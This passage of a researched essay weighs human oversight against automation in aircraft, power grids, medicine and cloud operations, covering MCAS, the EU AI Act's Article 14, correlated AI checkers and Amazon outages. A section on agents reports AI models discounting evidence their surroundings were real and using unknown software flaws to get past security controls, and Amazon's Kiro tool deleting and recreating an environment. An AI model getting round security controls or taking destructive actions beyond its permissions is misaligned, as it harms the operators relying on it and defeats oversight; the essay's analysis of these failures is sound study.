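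Finally, it matters whether the overruled side can undo the other's action. The ground-avoidance system on F-16 fighters takes control from the pilot for a few seconds and then returns it. Each MCAS command, however, left the stabiliser in a worse position until someone moved it back. A pilot's override can also be irreversible, since switching stall protection back on will not save an aircraft that has already stalled at 200 feet.

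### An expected-loss comparison

Let $p$ be the probability that the automation is right when it disagrees with the pilot. Let $L_h$ be the average loss if the pilot prevails but is wrong, and $L_a$ the average loss if the automation prevails but is wrong. If one of them must always prevail, it should be the automation when

$$p\,L_h > (1-p)\,L_a$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that pilots and stall protection disagree 1,000 times. The protection is right 980 times and acting on false data the other 20. If the pilot prevails when the protection is right, 5 per cent of cases end in a crash. If the protection prevails when it is wrong, 50 per cent of cases end in a crash with a powerful system, and 1 per cent with one whose commands are brief and limited.

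A third arrangement lets the protection override the pilot unless the pilot switches it off. Suppose pilots switch it off in 80 per cent of the false cases and, wrongly, in 10 per cent of the others. The expected numbers of crashes are then as follows.

| | Pilot always prevails | Protection always prevails | Pilot can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful protection | 49 | 10 | 6.9 |
| Limited protection | 49 | 0.2 | 4.9 |

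Of the 6.9 crashes, 4.9 come from wrongly switching off the protection ($98 \times 0.05$) and 2 come from false commands that the pilot fails to stop ($4 \times 0.5$).

The switch prevents more crashes than it causes when the protection is powerful, but causes more than it prevents when the protection is limited, because a limited system's false commands are hardly dangerous anyway. This supports an off switch for something like the original MCAS and explains why Airbus might sensibly refuse to fit Rogers's button. In this example, limiting the automation's power also saves more lives than changing who has final authority over the powerful version.

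The result depends heavily on $p$. With the powerful system, letting the automation always prevail causes fewer crashes than letting the pilot always prevail only if $p$ is above about 0.91. If a worse sensor made half of the 1,000 commands false, the pilot should always prevail. That rule would lead to 25 crashes, compared with 52.5 with a switch and 250 if the automation always prevailed.

A manufacturer cannot find $p$ from the automation's overall accuracy. Competent pilots rarely oppose sensible commands, so false commands will make up a larger share of disagreements than of all commands. Few companies are likely to have good data on disagreements, since they are rare and nobody knows what would have happened if the other side had prevailed.

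### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Among these are safety components in road traffic management, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Under Article 14, developers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

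- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system, with a button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. A separate article requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

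These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Aircraft and cars mostly remain under their own safety laws, and lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they revise those laws.

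Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not settle who should prevail in every disagreement between a human and an AI system. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, note that the Act allows fully automated operation, and that oversight measures can include built-in limits that the AI system cannot override. They defend human oversight on the grounds that AI trained on past data copes badly with unprecedented crises. But they accept that people make more errors of judgement under stress, so they match the form of oversight to the task.

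In one proposed scheme, automation acts alone when it has to balance a power grid within milliseconds. During steady operation, a person supervises and can interrupt. When an operator is restoring service after a failure, the system must wait for the operator's approval, because a mistake could do great harm. In a crisis, people set the goals and limits within which the AI works. This scheme fits the earlier evidence on takeover times better than a general requirement for a human in the loop does. The hard part is recognising that routine operation has become a crisis. Operators at Three Mile Island and in the Michigan pipeline's control room took hours to do so.

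A stop button is also of little use where shutting down is dangerous, as it is for a power grid. Designers of such systems first have to create a safe state that the button can put the system into.

### Oversight that people cannot perform

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for such oversight. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, so the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for them.

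Green argues that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. Green would then let the public review the plan and reject it.

His evidence mostly concerns decisions such as whom to release before trial, where an official may never learn whether overruling the algorithm was right. Pilots have much more training and usually see the results of their actions within seconds, so his pessimism does not apply directly to a cockpit. His remedy still applies. Boeing assumed pilots would stop a malfunctioning MCAS, and a realistic test, with all the false warnings sounding and crews who had not heard of the system, might have exposed the weakness of that assumption.

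Article 14 partly addresses Green's criticism, since it requires oversight to be effective and names automation bias as a danger. But being aware of a bias does not remove it. The article's effectiveness will depend on whether regulators require evidence that overseers can catch errors, or consider it enough that someone has been assigned the role and given a stop button.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes how a human operator can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She named the idea after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

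Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* uses the example of a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was streaming a television programme. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, whereas Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation.

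The case only partly fits Elish's idea, because the driver could have watched the road and was paid to do so. But Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly, and had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Blaming her alone would not change the job for the next driver.

In 2004, a man who had lost his wife and children in the Überlingen mid-air collision killed the Zurich air traffic controller who had been handling the aircraft. A Swiss court later convicted four other employees of the air traffic control company over the collision. The controller had made a mistake, but he had not decided how many people should work at night or what equipment would be out of service.

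Htin proposes to assign responsibility with a test from American negligence law, the Learned Hand formula. Someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden $B$ is less than the probability of harm $P$ multiplied by the size of the loss $L$:

$$B < P \times L$$

If no person could realistically check an AI system's output, the burden of checking it is effectively infinite, and a court cannot use the formula to decide what a reasonable operator should have done. Htin would therefore give operators' employers a duty to design a job that people can do, including practice in handling failures, and developers a duty to show that their system is robust. Both would have to monitor the system in use and report failures.

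The formula is easier to apply to the 737 MAX than to many AI systems. The aircraft already carried a second angle-of-attack sensor, so comparing the two readings would have cost little relative to the risk of losing an airliner. Courts would find it harder to judge a neural network whose developers cannot explain why it failed, and Htin warns that they may conclude somebody was careless simply because an accident happened. He would presume that the developer was negligent unless it could show that it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. That would make blame less likely to fall on the nearest operator, but a developer could formally comply with the standard and still leave the operator with an impossible job.

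## Whether AI systems could supply the stabilising judgement

Most arguments for keeping people in charge of safety-critical systems are about what those people do, such as noticing that a target no longer makes sense or reducing output to restore a safety margin. None of this obviously requires a human, and Ashby's law of requisite variety can be met by any regulator with enough responses. An AI system could do the same job if it was independent of the equipment it checked, had information about the system's state, and could change a goal that had become dangerous.

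An AI system would not have to be perfect to do better than people, who often fall short of this standard. The crew at Three Mile Island misjudged the state of their reactor, and airline crews rarely abandon unstabilised approaches.

### Diagnosing patients and forecasting storms

One of the best recent results for AI judgement comes from medicine. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents a study of the diagnostic system MAI-DxO, published in *Science* that October. In this system, several AI agents act as a panel of doctors that questions a simulated patient, orders tests and debates the diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for general physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80 per cent of the time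 and the physicians 47 per cent. 박's Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026) adds that there were 304 hard cases, and that physicians without reference materials got 22 per cent right.

Part of an operator's job resembles medical diagnosis. The crew at Three Mile Island had to decide which reading to check next and when to drop an explanation that no longer fitted. An AI system that does this well with blood tests and scans might also do it well with pressures and valve positions.

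But a simulated patient does not get worse while the panel debates, and doctors have already diagnosed every case. Plant operators may face a combination of faults that nobody has seen before, and investigating it can change the state of the plant. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Сизов's *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (2026) adds that the physicians worked alone, whereas specialists or teams usually handle such hard cases. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

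Weather forecasters already use AI in decisions that affect lives. AFP (2026), in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, reports that the US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks Google DeepMind's among its best tools. On average, its three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The meteorologist Michael Lowry reported in September 2026 that the DeepMind model had predicted the paths of that season's storms better than the centre's official forecasts, by up to 30 per cent at five days. The centre's forecasters could consult AI models when they wrote those forecasts, so they might have predicted storm paths better by copying DeepMind's. In the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, people who corrected a machine that outperformed them also tended to make its answers worse.

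Forecasting a hurricane is less like running a grid than diagnosis is, because a forecast does not affect the storm. On a grid, the forecast is part of the feedback loop. In the electricity market that Roozbehani and colleagues modelled, the operator's forecast set the price, which changed demand and made the forecast wrong. Forecasters can also score every hurricane forecast within days, while a national grid may go decades without a collapse to learn from. Even with a forecast, officials still have to decide whether to evacuate a city. They must weigh the harm of a needless evacuation against the risk of a late one, which is the kind of sacrifice judgement that resilience engineers want people to make.

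### When the second judge is a copy of the first

An organisation could have one AI system run a plant and another check it. How much the checker adds depends on whether the two fail at the same time. Reliability engineers often estimate this with a quantity called the beta factor, the share of failures that have a common cause. If each system misses a fault with probability $e$, and a share $\beta$ of those misses affects both at once, then the probability that both miss it is approximately

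$$\beta e + \bigl[(1-\beta)\,e\bigr]^2$$

Suppose that the first system misses 1 per cent of faults. The table compares four possible checkers.

| Checker | Faults it misses | Share of misses in common | Faults that both miss, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent AI | 1% | None | 100 |
| AI with some shared weaknesses | 1% | 10% | 1,081 |
| Near copy of the first AI | 1% | 50% | 5,025 |
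| Fully independent person | 10% | None | 1,000 |

In this example, a person who misses ten times as many faults as the AI is slightly more useful than a second AI that shares a tenth of its misses with the first. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the beta factor for two AI systems watching a power grid. Two copies of one model have the same gaps in their training, so their beta factor could be very high. Microsoft's panel may have this weakness if all of its agents run on one model. Debate can then expose a slip by one agent, but may not correct an error they all share.

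Buying the two systems from different companies would help, though perhaps less than one might expect. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that different people had written separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, partly because the programmers found the same parts of the problem difficult. AI models from different companies could also fail on the same inputs if they were trained on much of the same text.

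In *When Not to Automate*, a paper from the research laboratory of the bank Santander, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026) argue that AI systems fail together when conditions are new, ambiguous or hostile. They regard people as a layer of protection whose failures are not correlated with those of the machines. This overstates people's independence, because they may rely on the same faulty sensor as the AI or simply accept its answer. A person who reads the AI's conclusion before examining the evidence is no longer an independent judge. The study of medical diagnoses avoided this problem by pooling separate answers from doctors and AI models, and found that the two made different errors.

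### Agents that carry on with the task

A stabilising judge must also recognise when the situation differs from the one it was told to expect. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) found that Anthropic's models had pursued their tasks recklessly in some tests and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

*Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses a similar episode involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents used previously unknown software flaws to get past security controls and finish their work. Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, thinks this was less a mistake than a way of pursuing the agents' goal that no reasonable colleague would choose. He thinks more capable models may become harder to predict because their behaviour will be more complex but not necessarily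 more human.

Some companies may soon put agents "on call", as the first to respond when a computer service fails. The software developer Boris Tane proposes that agents investigate alarms, fix what they can, and contact a person only when they meet something new. Hochstein expects this to succeed in many cases. An agent's complexity gives it a wide range of responses, as Ashby's law requires, but also makes its behaviour hard for people to follow. Hochstein worries that an agent will one day fail to recognise that a problem is beyond it, and that its attempted repairs will make things worse. The engineers who step in will then have to understand the original fault and everything the agent has done since, possibly while it is still making changes.

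No such incident had happened when Hochstein wrote, so this is a prediction. It is plausible because simpler automation has already caused the same difficulty, as when the autopilot of the Boeing 747 over the Pacific masked a failing engine until the autopilot could no longer compensate. A company could reduce the danger by making an agent call a person after its first failed repair, and by giving engineers a way to stop its changes immediately. The company would lose some of the savings, because the agent would wake people for faults that a second attempt might have fixed.

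An agent that changes its own goals too readily would also be dangerous. If it is allowed to drop a production target that it decides no longer makes sense, it might drop a safety limit for the same reason. Designers could let it change the goal in one direction only. For example, an agent running a chemical plant could be allowed to reduce output whenever it was uncertain, but need a person's approval to increase output or relax a limit. This works only where less output is safer. On the Spanish grid in April 2025, cutting the output of renewable plants raised the voltage and helped to start the collapse.

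### Advice and control in infrastructure today

Many of the AI tools that infrastructure operators use or plan to use only give advice. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes current practice in power grids, railways and air traffic control. Staff from several European operators co-wrote the paper.

Grid engineers look for solutions largely by hand and test them in a simulator. They have plenty of data but limited access to automated assistants. Grid operators want an AI assistant that recommends ways to relieve an overloaded power line, such as rerouting current or changing which plants run, and learns from the engineers' responses. Each action has what Mussi and colleagues call a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action takes to work.

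Suppose an overloaded line will disconnect in 20 minutes and the available remedies take 12 minutes to work. The engineer has eight minutes to choose one, which is enough time to simulate two options if each simulation takes three minutes. An assistant that searched hundreds of options in one minute and proposed the best two would leave time to simulate both. The engineer would still make the decision, but would have better options. However, an engineer who trusted the assistant too much might skip the simulations or neglect a manual action that the assistant had not recommended. Mussi and colleagues warn that such misplaced trust could lead to cascading failures.

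Railways are considering giving AI direct control as well as an advisory role. In one arrangement, the AI detects a delay, chooses new train times and applies them, while supervisors review its performance and adjust its priorities. In another, dispatchers and the AI propose solutions and check each other's. Air traffic supervisors still decide by themselves when to split or merge sectors of airspace. A proposed system would predict when this is necessary and either recommend a plan or carry it out. Mussi and colleagues want final decisions to remain under human supervision and operators to be able to return to manual control, but acknowledge that nobody has settled how far such oversight is feasible. As Bainbridge would have expected, they also find that current decision-support tools often give people more monotonous monitoring to do.

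US energy officials have described other uses of AI that stop short of control. It is helping them find weaknesses in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026). An error in such a model could lead to a bad investment, but people would have months to find it. New York's regulators are more worried about utilities' own use of AI. They warn that using it to manage public utilities creates new risks for critical infrastructure (Walton, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, 2026).

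In *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) go further, saying that AI is becoming essential to managing the American energy grid, transport and communications. This is hard to reconcile with the largely manual control rooms that Mussi and colleagues describe, although the two papers cover different countries and "managing" a grid includes forecasting and maintenance as well as switching.

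The Carnegie study's more original point is that AI depends on data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications, while the operators of those services increasingly depend on AI. A grid operator whose AI tools ran in a data centre without enough backup power could lose them in a blackout, just when it needed them to restart the grid. Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to replace workers gradually, which would leave fewer opportunities for people to step in or reverse a decision. They compare the situation to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems that they still have.

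### What went wrong at Amazon

Cloud computing and online retail have adopted AI agents faster than power grids have, and Amazon has published its own accounts of two incidents in which AI tools played some part.

In December 2025, an AWS service that shows customers their costs was interrupted in one region. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* summarises press reports that the interruption lasted about 13 hours. The reports say it followed a decision by engineers to let Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes, after which Kiro deleted and recreated part of the working environment. Amazon blames incorrectly set access permissions and says that any tool or a manual change could have caused the same problem. It has since required a second person to review access to live systems.

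Several outages hit Amazon's shopping site within a week in early 2026. Amazon says only one involved AI tools. In that outage, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the error spread further than it should have. The company calls the cause unrelated to AI. Fortune (2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting the document was prepared for.

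Amazon's accounts suggest that better safeguards would have limited the damage in both cases. But its account of the retail outage includes bad advice from an AI tool as one of the steps, so it is odd to call the cause unrelated to AI. The incident also shows why an adviser can be dangerous without any power to act. The tool's advice was based on old information, and the engineer, who had final authority, acted on it. The engineer apparently had no independent way to notice the mistake, or did not use one.

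*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes a more careful arrangement used by an AWS team. When an alarm went off at 2:33 one Sunday morning, an agent took under 14 minutes to produce a diagnosis with evidence and a recommended action, and the engineer on duty decided what to do. Of the agent's tool calls, 96.9 per cent only read information, and the team can require approval for the rest. The account is the company's own success story and gives only one example. The percentage is also a poor measure of risk, because a single change can do more harm than a thousand reads. Restricting the agent's ability to make changes is still sensible, since its mistakes then have to get past a person before they affect customers.

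AI can also destabilise a system without operating it. In November 2026, banks and government agencies had a series of outages. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, explains that technical staff were hurrying to repair security flaws that AI had found, and that some of the repairs caused failures. AI had sped up the discovery of flaws more than organisations had sped up the testing of repairs. Repairing the flaws more slowly would have allowed more testing but left them open to attackers for longer.

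### Oversight to suit the task

Sharma and Pursiainen propose a scheme that lets AI act alone on a grid within milliseconds but requires approval when operators restore service. The scheme depends on being able to switch between these arrangements. Drawing on technical standards, they argue that an AI system should have more autonomy only if people can monitor it, interrupt it and take control in time. The standards also allow non-AI safety equipment to protect a machine that AI controls. For instance, a simple pressure switch that shuts a valve does not share a neural network's blind spots, and an engineer can test it fully.

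This is expensive. Sharma and Pursiainen call for substantial investment in simulators, exercises and operators' experience, and warn that constant AI alerts can overload human supervisors. An organisation also has to pay staff who are idle most of the time and who lose their skills unless they practise.

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues try to put these hidden costs into the decision to automate. Their protocol first asks whether automating a role would bring a net benefit of at least 15 per cent, then scores four risks from 0 to 1. The risk to resilience is

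$$RR = 0.35\,RC + 0.35\,AD + 0.30\,CR$$

where $RC$ reflects how hard it would be to recover without the automation, $AD$ how poorly it would detect new threats, and $CR$ how many other automated systems depend on the role. If the score reaches 0.70, the organisation keeps the human role.

In the researchers' example, a loan-approval role has no manual fallback and three systems that depend on it, yet it scores about 0.61 and passes. In Britain it would still get a human supervisor, because it fails a separate check on regulation. Connections to other automated systems can add at most 0.30 to the score, so no number of them alone can make a role fail. The researchers chose the weights by consensus at one bank's laboratory and expect other industries to choose their own. A grid operator would have good reason to give these connections more weight, since a cascade can begin with a part that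 looks unimportant by itself.

The protocol also gives a warning when automation takes up at least 80 per cent of a process's working time. A legal requirement for human involvement at any step cancels the warning, even if the person at that step could not run the rest of the process by hand. A better condition for cancelling it would be a recent test in which staff had done so.

Suppose a water company expects its AI control system to fail badly once in ten years, at a cost of £50 million unless staff can run the network by hand. A fallback that always worked would be worth £5 million a year. If the staff had never practised and would succeed only half the time, the fallback would be worth £2.5 million a year. Drills that raised their chance of success to 90 per cent would add £2 million a year to that value, so they would be worth paying for if they cost £1 million a year. But manual operation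 is less efficient, and a mistake during a drill could interrupt the supply. The drills also save nothing in the nine years out of ten when the AI does not fail, so a manager under pressure to cut costs may well cancel them.

Pendleton and colleagues argue that operators should build in resilience now, before AI is so embedded in infrastructure that changing course becomes prohibitively expensive. Acting early also matters for manual fallbacks because many operators still employ people who ran their systems before AI arrived. These people could train others and say whether a drill was realistic. Once they retire, a company that wants a fallback will have to reconstruct their knowledge from manuals.
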